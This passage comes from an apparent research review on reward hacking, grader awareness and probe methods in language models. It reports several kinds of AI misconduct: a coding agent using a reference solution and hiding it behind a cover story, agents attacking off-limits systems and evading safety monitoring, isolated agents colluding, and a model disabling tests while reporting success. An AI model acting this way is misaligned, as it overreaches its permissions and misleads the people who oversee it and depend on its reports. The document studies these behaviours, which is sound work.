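The card gives an example of exploitative awareness elsewhere. A coding agent was working in a project whose version history contained the reference solution, and no rule forbade looking at it. The model recognized in its chain of thought that the task was graded and decided to use the solution. It justified one choice as good engineering and did not mention the reference solution in its final report. At the point where it gave that justification, the NLA described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and "not just 'matching the grader'". If the description is accurate, the model represented its own explanation as a cover story.

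Anthropic presented the rates in a chart. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the following figures from it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Digital Applied's analysis for software developers, *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), gives the same figures.

| Coding environments | Episodes with unspoken awareness of a grader | Episodes with exploitative awareness |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of grader hacking | About 24% | About 6% |
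| Low risk of grader hacking | About 3% | About 0.5% |

The difference between the environments is more informative than the rates themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar 50-token method to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test. It flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, and they treated this 4 percent as a rough noise level. The 3 percent in low-risk environments could therefore be mostly noise. The method also undercounted in one safety test, detecting suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

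To check the NLA, Anthropic's researchers built probes from contrasting prompts. They recorded the activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions, which added, for example, that the work was part of a training episode and that a language model would grade its style. The difference between the short prompt's activation and each longer prompt's activation gave a direction for a form of grader awareness. They then measured how closely the activations at the same 50 tokens aligned with each direction.

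The activations lined up more closely in high-risk environments than in low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, they lined up more closely in the episodes the NLA had marked as aware. The second comparison is better evidence because the difference between the two types of environment can't explain it. But both methods read the same activations, and both might respond to tasks that only look like graded exercises.

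A third method used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, but it yielded no usable measure of grader awareness. Anthropic suggests that the right features may be missing, or that its way of interpreting them may have been inadequate, because awareness of a grader is made up of several simpler ideas. The model may therefore represent its grader through a combination of features for training, judgment and style, instead of a single "grader" feature.

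The system card's results on a related property, the model's awareness of being tested, are another reason for caution. Anthropic measured it with an NLA, with probes, and by asking the model afterwards how artificial a conversation seemed. Each method could distinguish tests from real use, but the methods often disagreed about individual conversations. An NLA could similarly be right that awareness of being graded is more common in one environment than in another, but wrong about many individual episodes.

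Awareness of the grader rose during training, mainly in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor searched the chains of thought for mentions of guidelines or instructions that did not exist in the task. It also flagged more episodes as training went on, but far fewer than the NLA did, which fits Anthropic's finding that the model almost never put this awareness into words. One would expect this increase if representing a model-based grader helped the model earn reward, but no comparison run used the same tasks with a different grader.

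### What changed when researchers suppressed it

To steer the model, Anthropic computed three directions from prompts like those behind the probes. The first contrasted ordinary coding with coding that takes place in a training environment "and will be graded". The second contrasted ordinary coding with exploiting a language-model judge, and the third contrasted it with using a style that exploits such a judge. Anthropic then suppressed each direction at every layer while the model worked on a sample of high-risk tasks.

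They measured three habits in how the model presented its work:

- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

Suppressing the directions made these habits less common and lowered the reward the model earned for its behavior. Suppressing the most specifically targeted direction lowered the reward most. The researchers noticed little change in the content or implementation of the solutions, but they did not measure this.

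A drop in reward could also mean that steering had damaged the model, so the researchers kept the steering weak enough to have a negligible effect on output quality. They also prepared a control direction from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station. Earlier work on Claude Opus 4.8 shows why controls are needed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that misaligned behavior increased when the model's awareness of being tested was suppressed, but also increased, by less, when meaningless control directions were suppressed.

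The Mythos 5 experiment is fairly good evidence that a representation related to grading helps cause these habits, but it is less clear that the representation concerns only the grader. All three habits involve explaining oneself to someone who will judge the work, and users judge it too. A direction extracted from prompts about judges might also represent how the work will look to any reader, in which case suppressing it would make the model explain itself less to anyone. Suppressing the most specific direction reduced reward the most, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

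If the habits come partly from aiming to satisfy the grader, they are poor evidence that the model worked carefully. A developer who reads "this was a judgment call" may take it as a sign that the model weighed the options, when the model included the remark because the grader tended to reward it. Digital Applied therefore advises developers to read the model's reports on its own work critically.

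Anthropic considers the effects mostly superficial and sees no cause for concern about the model's alignment, though it thinks grader awareness needs monitoring. Mowshowitz is more worried. He argues that such training teaches a model to do what will look good instead of what is good, and that this could affect its behavior even where there is no grader. Anthropic expects that its alignment tests would have revealed such a general tendency, but it concedes that the tests may not represent real use and that the model's awareness of being tested may distort the results. The researchers suggest a more direct experiment, which they did not run. It would strengthen the grader directions instead of suppressing them and check whether exploitative behavior increases.

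### Deployment and edited prompts

The model showed little grader awareness in transcripts of real work inside Anthropic. Digital Applied puts the rate at about 3 percent, the same as in the low-risk coding environments. Since programming alone did not produce the awareness, the model must have been responding to something specific to the high-risk environments. Behavior that depends partly on expecting a grader may therefore not carry over from training to deployment.

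To find out what the model was responding to, the researchers made some training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and adding parts of the software that connects the model to its tools in deployment. The three presentation habits became less common and the reward fell, much as they had under steering. But grader awareness, as measured by the NLA, fell only modestly.

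If awareness of the grader alone caused the habits, it should have fallen along with them. Anthropic concludes that other features of the training prompts also contribute. Training could have tied some of the habits directly to certain kinds of prompts, so that they occur without any awareness of a grader.

The measure may also have been too coarse to detect the change. If an episode counts as aware whether 1 or 30 of its 50 tokens show awareness, awareness could weaken considerably without lowering the number of aware episodes. To measure the model's awareness of being tested, Anthropic used a finer scale, the share of 300 sampled tokens that showed awareness. That scale might have shown a larger drop on the edited prompts.

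### Other Claude models

Anthropic had reported unspoken grader awareness two weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Its researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from throughout that model's reinforcement learning and applied an NLA to 50 tokens in each. In about 5 percent of episodes, they found unspoken awareness of a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. This awareness appeared even in otherwise neutral code and in text addressed to users. Anthropic called the result preliminary and suspected that the true rate was higher.

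They judged the awareness exploitative in 0.5 percent of episodes, but this figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, where thinking about grading is less surprising. Neither rate is directly comparable with the Mythos 5 rates, which come from selected coding environments. The Opus 4.8 result does show that unspoken awareness occurred in more than one model.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported on awareness that the model expressed openly. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model already reasoned openly about a grader in most of its long coding-agent episodes, excluding cases where the prompt mentioned one. The rate hardly changed during training, whereas it grew in o3 and in Mythos 5's high-risk environments. The model must therefore have acquired the tendency before reinforcement learning, perhaps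 from training data that other models had written.

This open reasoning doesn't contradict the finding that Mythos 5 almost always left its awareness of being graded unstated, because the two models' monitors looked for different things. The Mythos 5 monitor searched for references to nonexistent instructions. The Mythos 5.1 monitor counted any reasoning about a grader or reward, even when the grader was a fixed program that checks the answer.

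Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reasoned about graders at similar rates on matched tasks from 16 coding environments, which the researchers had chosen for high awareness of grading. In environments meant to train good behavior, Mythos 5.1's rate was only about 5 percent by the end of training. Anthropic is more concerned about awareness in these environments, because a model that recognizes such a grader could undermine the company's oversight.

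Frequent reasoning about graders did not come with frequent successful cheating. The researchers looked for episodes in which a model earned reward after trying to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. This happened in about 0.06 percent of Mythos 5.1's episodes in a large group of coding environments, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. But Mythos 5.1 tried to cheat far more often than it succeeded, so the low rate may be partly due to environments that blocked its attempts.

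### Whether the model still knows what works

None of these experiments compared what a Claude model represented about its code before and after reinforcement learning, as the frozen-probe experiment did for the small bluffing models. But several observations suggest that Mythos 5 represents both the grader and whether code works.

Suppressing the grader directions left the model's solutions largely intact, so its ability to program did not seem to depend on those directions. This result is weak evidence about graders in general, because the high-risk environments used model-based graders that could reward writing style. Training only against a faulty test suite would reward learning how to present work less, and learning which errors pass more.

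Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic planted flaws in existing code. Digital Applied reports that Mythos 5 detected every planted flaw, as Opus 4.8 had, but was more likely than Opus 4.8 to describe them as deliberate design decisions instead of mistakes. Mythos 5 could not have found the flaws if it had lost track of whether code works, so the problem was in how it described them. Nobody has shown that awareness of a grader was the cause.

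Opus 4.8's activations show more directly what a model knows but doesn't report. When a user asked the model to describe an image that wasn't there, it invented a description. Its chain of thought never acknowledged that the image was missing, but a feature for "missing attachment" was active while it reasoned. In other cases, a feature for "not legitimate" became active as the model gave up a correct claim because the user objected. Anthropic describes these as cases where the model knew its output was wrong, though not necessarily as strategic deception.

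## Hacker-Opus and the dispute over habits versus pursuit of the grade

For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026), Anthropic researchers took a checkpoint from early in Claude Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning and deliberately trained it at large scale on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew were hackable. Anthropic normally tries to keep exploitable graders out of its training runs. The researchers think the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, plausibly resembles what a real training run might produce if the company made no effort to prevent or detect reward hacking.

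Anthropic had earlier built a model to get high scores from reward models, but that model learned about its graders from documents the researchers wrote. Hacker-Opus practiced hacks that real training environments allow, so it is better evidence of what outcome rewards can teach.

### With and without a grader

Hacker-Opus learned to hack its training environments, and then behaved much worse in tests outside them. In simulated security exercises, it attacked off-limits systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never made an unauthorized attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. In its chains of thought, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

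In one exercise, Hacker-Opus described an outside system as real and attacked it anyway. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered a similar attack and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared real, then went ahead. So at least in these samples, the model still understood its situation while pursuing the grade.

The model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misbehaving would not have raised its score. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, of sabotaging research, or of seeking reward beyond the current *episode* (a single attempt at a task). They also found no sign of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behavior becomes malicious in general. When the model served as a monitor for reward hacking, it did not cover up its own hacking.

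Hacker-Opus thought about graders and evaluations much more than usual, but it did not seem aware of its tendency to hack. Asking such a model whether it cheats is therefore a poor way to find out. The researchers also warn that ordinary behavioral tests of alignment would hardly reveal that anything was wrong.

They describe Hacker-Opus as a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for a model that does whatever it believes will score well in the current attempt. Turner had conceded that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, and that seems to have happened here. The model pursued the score in unfamiliar tests, using methods it had to work out as it went along. This is some of the strongest evidence so far that a model can pursue acceptance as a goal.

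Hacker-Opus's good behavior without a grader is harder to interpret because it fits two explanations. The model may pursue only a high score, and so have no reason to misbehave when there is no score to gain, or it may have learned to pursue scores only in tasks that resemble its training. The comparison with the starting checkpoint also can't isolate the effect of the extra hacking, because Hacker-Opus had gone through more reinforcement learning too.

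### What the OpenAI agents wanted

Anthropic's simulations included versions of several real incidents. In the best known, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026) and Redwood Research investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had worked out a way to communicate. About 700 joined the attack.

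*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason, judging by their chains of thought, was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or resources that the group could share.

By then the agents had a way to cheat on every task, which they had found within four hours. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and wrongly concluded from it that the scorer would fail any answer that had clearly come from cheating. So they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

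Agents with a fixed habit of cheating would have submitted the answer, but these agents held back because of a false belief about what the grader would accept. Greenblatt notes that they also rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Some agents ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this unless it had already given up on getting one. The term "reward-on-the-episode seeker" may therefore be too simple to describe many agents working together.

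The evidence about motives has two weaknesses. The agents read one another's messages, so 700 agents giving similar reasons are not 700 independent observations. Also, a model's written reasons may not be what drives its behavior. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to judge loan applications by a hidden rule, then made it answer without writing any reasoning, and its answers stayed mostly the same. That problem is less serious here because a research effort lasting several days, unlike a loan decision, almost certainly needs written reasoning.

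Hacker-Opus took part in Anthropic's simulated versions of all these incidents, and the researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training is a plausible risk factor for the real ones. The simulations show that such training could produce this behavior, but they can't show that it did so at OpenAI.

### Reflexes and pursuit

People who had used the same models for months found these incidents hard to reconcile with their own experience. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2026) wrote a long essay about this discrepancy. Nostalgebraist used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day, mostly for programming and discussing software design, and had not seen it cheat, although METR had found that the model cheated too often on METR's tasks to receive a meaningful score.

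The essay argues that the model would be nearly useless if it chased a grade in everything it did, because it would waste time looking for hidden scoring rules in conversations that have none. People pay for these models and get real work out of them, so something must be different about everyday use.

Nostalgebraist first distinguishes two possible results of reinforcement learning. A *reflex* is a behavior that stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation. In *flexible pursuit*, the model keeps the same goal but changes its behavior as new evidence comes in. A model with a reflex for flattery would flatter even someone who hates being flattered, whereas a model pursuing approval would notice and try something else.

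The essay's main example of a reflex is the stock phrasing of Claude Fable 5, including its habit of drawing attention to its own honesty. Even after a user convinces the model that these phrases have the wrong effect, and it explains accurately why they fail with that user, it writes them again. Nostalgebraist suspects that training used automated judges and that these phrases easily satisfied them. If the same phrases work on nearly every task, the model gains nothing by thinking about the judge each time.

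Nostalgebraist holds that nearly all the familiar flaws models show in everyday use are reflexes, including verbal tics and failing to mention problems in finished work. A model pursues the grade when it perceives a *graded episode*, the essay's term for a task that looks as though it will be scored. Such tasks are easy to recognize because their designers want the model to know what counts as success. Nostalgebraist compares the model to a person who tries to get marks in an exam but doesn't search for a hidden marking scheme at work.

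An informal comparison illustrates the idea. Nostalgebraist sometimes had Claude improve a piece of work in a loop, with an automated judge scoring each attempt. Claude fixated on the score and found solutions that met the judge's criteria but missed their point. When nostalgebraist removed the score and gave Claude the same criteria as a guide to what was wanted, the results were far better, though perhaps slightly worse by the judge's standards.

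This is an anecdote, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, and the essay presents the whole account as a hypothesis. But the hypothesis is testable, and if it is right, developers who run agents in automatic loops toward a measurable goal may be bringing out the behavior they least want.

### Schoen's reply

Bronson Schoen, who worked on both of the o3 studies, disagreed in a long exchange under the essay. Schoen first argued that models do adapt to what they expect the grader to reward, as the grader gap in o3's checkpoints shows. Nostalgebraist had already accepted this for graded tasks and cited the study in the essay.

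Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as dependent on the kind of task as well as the model. They suggest that in ordinary chat a model might rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users, but that it might reason about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training. The two sides are closer on this point than they sound. Schoen said that nobody claims models hack all the time, and that nostalgebraist had retreated from the essay's broad claims to a weaker and more reasonable one.

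They disagree more about everyday use. Schoen thinks that nostalgebraist relies too much on personal experience and that most people who use these models for coding see them reward hack fairly regularly. Schoen cites an essay in which Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, describes models overselling their work and cheating on difficult tasks. Rogero likewise concludes that AI agents often cheat and reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes while citing the instructions that forbid it.

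Nostalgebraist replied that regular hacking during coding is consistent with the essay, which already says that such behavior depends on context and probably appears in only part of ordinary use. The essay also treats the flaws Greenblatt describes as reflexes, because they don't adapt to each user and persist in the same form even when users try to stop them.

The argument that these flaws are reflexes has a gap. A user who complains about stock phrases gives the model evidence about what the user wants, but not about what the grader used in training rewards. A model still trying to score well with that grader would therefore have no reason to stop using them. If the grader always rewards the same phrases, a reflex and an attempt to earn a high score produce the same text, and user complaints can't show which one is responsible.

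Nostalgebraist partly anticipates this. A judge that rewarded user satisfaction could detect from the transcript that this user was unhappy, so Claude should stop using the phrases if it had a good internal model of that judge. The judge must therefore reward the phrases themselves, and a fixed habit is enough to earn that reward. This inference is reasonable, but it shows only that the model doesn't need to represent the judge. Anthropic's steering experiment on Mythos 5 suggests that representations related to grading help cause some of these habits, although nostalgebraist points out that the steered model gave less weight to the judge and did not adapt to a new preference.

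Schoen also questioned the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol is good at software design because skills from graded tasks carried over to ungraded ones. Schoen argued that companies probably train on design too, with one model grading another's work against a model-written rubric. If so, Sol may behave well in design discussions because its design work had different graders, rather than none.

One reader took this further and argued that when a grader is simple, a model can guess what it rewards and optimize for that. When the grader combines many criteria and the prompt looks like real work, guessing is hard, and the easiest way to score well is to do what the user wants. On this account, the model's behavior depends on how easily it can guess the reward, not on whether the task looks graded.

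Another reader suggested that the important factor is how long the model works without a person checking on it. Exam-like tasks tend to be long and unsupervised, while nostalgebraist's sessions involve frequent guidance. This fits Greenblatt's experience. His agents often run by themselves on large tasks, he finds more cheating when more agent labor goes into a task, and the models respond readily to even a hint from a person. The same reader once set a model to loop until a few hundred test cases passed. Hours later it reported success, but it had disabled 15 of the tests and written fixed answers for another 10.

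Compared with ordinary use, benchmarks tend to combine a visible score, a grader that is easy to guess, and a long stretch without supervision. Neither nostalgebraist's experience nor Greenblatt's can separate the effects of these differences. An experiment could do so fairly easily by giving a model the same task with and without a score and varying how often a person checks in.

Several readers also doubted that reflexes and pursuit are different in kind. As training becomes more varied, a reflex may depend on more features of the situation, until it is hard to distinguish from a strategy. *Physics of RL* treats fixed behaviors and reasoning about reward as competitors, with varied training favoring the reasoning. But a model could also move gradually from fixed behaviors to reasoning.

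### Objections to the idea of metagaming

Nostalgebraist also objects to the term *metagaming*, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya use for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in a prompt. Whether the grader lies outside a scenario depends on what the prompt's author intended, and the model has only the text.

Suppose Alice and Bob each write nearly the same programming task. Alice sees the task as complete in itself and finds it odd if the model reasons about grading. Bob expects the model to consider how he will judge the result, because that is part of understanding what a good result would be. Reasoning about grading then counts as metagaming on Alice's task but not on Bob's. A model that tries to work out which of them wrote its task is already reasoning about someone outside the scenario.

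One of the published transcripts shows how difficult this can be. The late o3 checkpoint had to say whether a benchmark question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". Nostalgebraist found the wording too unclear to identify the expected answer without looking up the paper behind the test. The model, which had no web access, tried to recall that paper, as a puzzled person might.

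Schoen agreed that the definition needs work but argued that many cases are clear. For example, a model with an ordinary task may reason that it should not cheat because something might be monitoring it, even though the task mentions no monitor. Schoen had included the confusing transcript to show that such reasoning can be too tangled to classify as aligned or misaligned. Schoen also said that the original post never called metagaming harmful in itself.

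The objection makes individual rates of metagaming hard to interpret, since another judge might draw the boundary elsewhere. It is a much weaker objection to the finding that metagaming grew during o3's training. An unclear definition applies equally to early and late checkpoints that answer the same prompts, so it can't easily explain why the late one did more of whatever the monitor counted. Grader-modeling doesn't have this problem, because it depends on which representation a model uses to choose its answer, not on what the prompt's writer intended.

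Nostalgebraist similarly objects to the term "reward hacking" because it seems to blame a system for finding the best solution to a badly chosen objective. The objection is fair for older game-playing systems, which had no way of knowing what their designers meant. One reader replied that language models are different because they have a concept of the intended solution and choose to ignore it. Evidence for this reply comes from the exercises in which Hacker-Opus recognized that its targets were real.

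### Separate personas for separate contexts

A third account starts from the *persona selection model*, Anthropic's explanation of how AI assistants behave. A language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. Later training strengthens and refines this character.

Betley (2026), in *RL creates split personas*, argues that reinforcement learning splits a model's persona by teaching the model to adopt, in each context, whichever persona is most likely to earn reward there. A persona here includes beliefs as well as values, so the same model could believe different things in different contexts.

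Suppose 5 of 100 training environments reward hacking and the other 95 reward honest work. Each hackable environment teaches the model that hacking is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in tasks like that one. The other 95 largely cancel the general lesson but have little effect on the narrower one, because they contain few similar tasks. The model therefore ends up behaving well almost everywhere and hacking in a few recognizable situations.

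Experiments on other kinds of bad behavior show that training can have this effect. In a podcast interview written up by Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans describes a model trained on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes for other food. The model usually behaved normally but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt had nothing to do with food.

Betley applies the idea to an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real system during a test. The model noted that the attack would be wrong if the system were real, then concluded on thin evidence that it was in a simulation. If training sometimes rewards attacks on real systems and never penalizes them, recognizing that a system is real earns a model no extra reward, so training would favor the conclusion that everything is simulated. The same model might still answer sensibly if asked whether the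 system looked real.

This possibility bears on whether modeling the grader replaces knowledge of the world. A model can hack while still knowing the facts, as Hacker-Opus does. But a model that comes to believe whatever permits the rewarded action has lost that knowledge, at least in that context, even without reasoning about a grader. Mythos 5 may be an example, though it could also have made an ordinary mistake.

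Betley also suggests why models talk about graders. A model with a strongly ethical persona is unlikely to write that it will now do something bad, so training rarely reinforces such a statement. It is more likely to write a justification, and "the grader would want this" can justify almost anything. On this view, mentions of the grader may be excuses for actions the model would take anyway. Betley gives this only about a 30 percent chance of explaining the observed behavior, and says the wider account of personas is far from proven.

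Some evidence suggests that models justify their hacks. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. To Thaman, this suggested that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Schoen agreed that excuses are part of the explanation, and had seen models correctly work out how a grader scored a task, then insist that it rewarded breaking the rules. But Schoen added that by the end of o3's training, reasoning about graders also seemed to earn the model more reward. If so, training could have reinforced that reasoning for the reward it earned, apart from its use as an excuse.

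### If the grader's preference changes

The three accounts differ most clearly in what they imply about a model that learns its grader now rewards something else. The predictions in the table follow from the accounts, although their proponents did not put them in these terms.

| Account | In a task that looks graded | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Nostalgebraist: reflexes, plus pursuit in graded episodes | The model follows the new preference | Its habits stay the same |
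| Schoen: models adapt to the grader | The model follows the new preference | It adapts at least some of the time, especially in coding |
| Betley: split personas | The persona's behavior stays the same, unless the news makes the model adopt another persona | The same |

Betley illustrates the difference with an extreme case. Suppose training rewards a model for giving one-word answers whenever a prompt contains the word "banana". If the model were trying to please a grader, it would have to believe that a grader with this strange preference exists. Betley doubts that the model believes this. If Betley is right, telling the model that the grader now prefers long answers should not change its answers.

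The results from coding tasks mostly count against this prediction. The o3 checkpoints' code and honesty changed with their beliefs about the grader, and learning to hack tests made an open model more responsive to the grader's preferences in code style. A persona that had learned only to cheat on tests would not explain either result.

The split-persona account is consistent with these results if one of the personas tries to please graders. But then it makes the same prediction as nostalgebraist's account and adds little to it. Betley accepts that both accounts may be correct and describe different kinds of misalignment. Grader-pleasing doesn't explain the seafood model well, for instance, because nothing about the sea suggests a grader.

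The Hugging Face agents' behavior is also closer to pursuit of the grade than to a reflex, since a mistaken belief about the scorer changed what they did for days. Nostalgebraist would expect this too, because a security benchmark is very clearly a graded episode. The same is true of Hacker-Opus. Such evidence rules out the idea that models have only reflexes, but it can't show whether nostalgebraist or Schoen is right, because they agree about graded tasks.

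Written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Nostalgebraist expects pursuit to show up in the chain of thought more often than reflexes do, because adapting to new evidence takes thought. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted in its favor in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, the model acted in the grader's favor without writing about the grader. It could have done so by reflex, or it could have pursued the grade without writing down its reasoning.

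A better test would apply the o3 study's two-copy method to ordinary conversations. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that graders reward its stock phrases and another on documents saying that graders penalize them, then count the phrases in everyday chats. If both copies used the phrases equally often, the phrases would be a reflex in that setting; if not, the model would be adapting to a grader even there, as Schoen's account suggests. Repeating the chats with a visible score would directly test nostalgebraist's claim, which implies that the copies should differ only when the score is visible.

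## How to tell a feature that tracks the grader from one that tracks the world

Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader can show that those beliefs affect its answers, but not what a particular feature in its activations represents. If the grader is usually right, a probe's accuracy doesn't show what the feature represents either.

Consider 100 programs that a model wrote and a test suite graded:

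| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 | 0 |
| Wrong | 2 | 50 |

A feature that represents acceptance perfectly is high for the 50 accepted programs and low for the other 50. If used to detect correctness, it classifies 98 programs correctly and misclassifies only the two incorrect programs that were accepted. A feature that represents correctness perfectly predicts acceptance equally well. The two features differ only on those two programs, so only those programs can provide evidence of whether a feature tracks acceptance or correctness.

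A feature could also stand for a combination, such as "this will pass although it is wrong":

| What the feature stands for | 48 correct, accepted | 2 wrong, accepted | 50 wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | Low | Low |
| Will be accepted | High | High | Low |
| Will be accepted although wrong | Low | High | Low |

Probes for reward hacking usually target the pattern in the bottom row. To represent reward hacking in general, a model must represent both what passes and what is right, so finding such a representation would be evidence that modeling the grader had not replaced modeling the world. But a feature that responds only to how a hack is written would show the same pattern.

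Real graders also reject some right answers, as rule-based mathematics checkers often do. A correctness feature should be high for these answers and an acceptance feature low. They can also help rule out a feature for "this answer looks ordinary", which could be low for accepted errors because they look odd. If a right answer is rejected because the checker can't parse its notation, it may look odd too, so this feature should be low for it while a correctness feature should be high.

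Researchers can try to tell a feature that tracks the grader from one that tracks the world in four ways. They can score the feature on cases where the grader's verdict differs from the truth, compare a probe frozen before training with one refitted afterwards, change the feature or the model's beliefs and observe the model's behavior, or check whether the feature persists where nothing is graded.

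### Scoring a feature on the disagreements

One simple score is how often the feature ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, counting only accepted answers. The example contains 96 pairs of one correct and one wrong accepted program (48 × 2). A feature that tracks correctness perfectly ranks the correct program higher in every pair, for an AUROC of 1. A feature that tracks acceptance perfectly gives every accepted program the same score, so its AUROC is only 0.5. Over all 100 programs, the same acceptance feature would have an AUROC of 0.98 as a detector of correctness.

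*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) used this score on four datasets. The concern was that AI systems might manipulate several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. One dataset represents the diamond in the vault with short Python programs, which may remove a "Diamond" object and hide the loss from three checks. Another contains programs with five to ten tests each. One of its accepted errors is a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first, which passes because its tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

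The researchers built these discrepancies by hand and trained models to predict the measurements. They then tried to tell real successes from fake ones using true labels only for a *trusted set* of easy cases, where the measurements always match the truth. For programs, the trusted set was functions of at most four lines.

A probe trained on the trusted set could learn either correctness or acceptance, because the two never differ there. One technique tries to prevent the probe from learning acceptance by removing it from the activations first:

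*z*′ = *z* − (*z* · *n*) *n*

Here *z* is an activation, and *n* is the unit vector pointing from the average activation of examples that failed at least one measurement to the average for those that passed them all. After this step, a linear probe can no longer use the difference between those averages. The researchers then trained a new probe on the trusted set, hoping it would find the truth instead.

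Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. But on a dataset of stories about AI systems with profit targets, probes trained on the trusted set tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On the programs with tests, no technique performed nearly as well as a model trained on true labels. The model in that experiment had only 2 billion parameters and predicted the tests poorly, so this result is weak evidence about larger models.

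Mallen and colleagues had more success in 2023 with "quirky" models, which they had fine-tuned to answer incorrectly. Probes on the middle layers recovered correct answers, according to *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026). Those models learned their errors through fine-tuning, though, so the result doesn't show what happens when a grader rewards the errors.

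A high score on disagreements can also come from something visible in the text. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small Qwen model trained with GRPO on math problems whose checker had a planted loophole. A probe detected the hacks almost perfectly, but each hack was a value copied from the prompt, so a simple text search could find them as well.

Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar problem when they probed four code models for the final value of a variable in a Python program. For three of the models, the probes were right about 28 to 37 percent of the time. Guessing from the full list of values would have been right 10 percent of the time, but guessing among the values visible in the prompt would have been right about 31 percent of the time. The results therefore gave little sign that the probes detected anything the models had worked out about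 the programs.

A probe that recovers the correct answer when a model gives a wrong one doesn't show that the model concealed it. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample in which a model scores two possible answers. It always gives the first a 0, and it gives the second −2 when the first is correct and −1 when the second is correct. The model always chooses the first answer because 0 is the higher score, but the second answer's score shows which one is correct. Researchers should check what can be read from a model's output probabilities before concluding that the model contains information that its output doesn't.

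### What a "shortcut" direction stands for

The name researchers give a direction can also mislead. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) looked for three concepts in models that had learned to overwrite their tests: shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to code and used the average difference in activations between the two sentences in each pair as the concept's direction.

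The shortcut direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, while control directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Hacks also scored higher than correct solutions. The tests accept both, so a feature that tracked only acceptance would not show this difference, and the direction better fits the "accepted although wrong" pattern. It may still respond to attempting a shortcut rather than succeeding with one. Many of the models' rewritten tests failed early in training, and comparing those attempts with later, successful ones would help settle this.

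The deception and evaluation-awareness directions followed the hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did. Wu and Tang concluded that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking, rather than as deliberate or evaluator-aware strategy. But their sentence pairs don't separate these ideas cleanly. In one shortcut pair, a metric rewards closing support tickets. One sentence describes a plan to raise the score by closing tickets without fixing anything, and the other describes a plan to fix the problems. Another shortcut pair involves an evaluator that checks for certain keywords. The evaluation-awareness pairs, meanwhile, are mostly about being watched. The result therefore fits grader-modeling better than the directions' names suggest, because the "shortcut" direction partly represents exploiting a grader.

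### Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one

If a frozen probe still separates true cases from false ones after training, as it did in Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models, the old representation has probably survived. If only a refitted probe works, the information is still present but in a changed form.

Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model at successive points in its GRPO training on code. They used a task unrelated to grading, in which the prompt paired names with words, added distracting text, and then asked which word went with one of the names. A probe for the right word was 86.4 percent accurate before training. By the end of training, the frozen probe's accuracy had fallen to 71.4 percent and the refitted probe's to 79.2 percent. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, but the researchers warn against treating that half as information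 that moved and the rest as information that disappeared.

Results differ on how far such directions move. Nabi's reasoning direction changed a lot, while Wu and Tang's three directions barely changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99. But Wu and Tang measured this on their general sentences, and the model's representation of hacking in code could have changed more.

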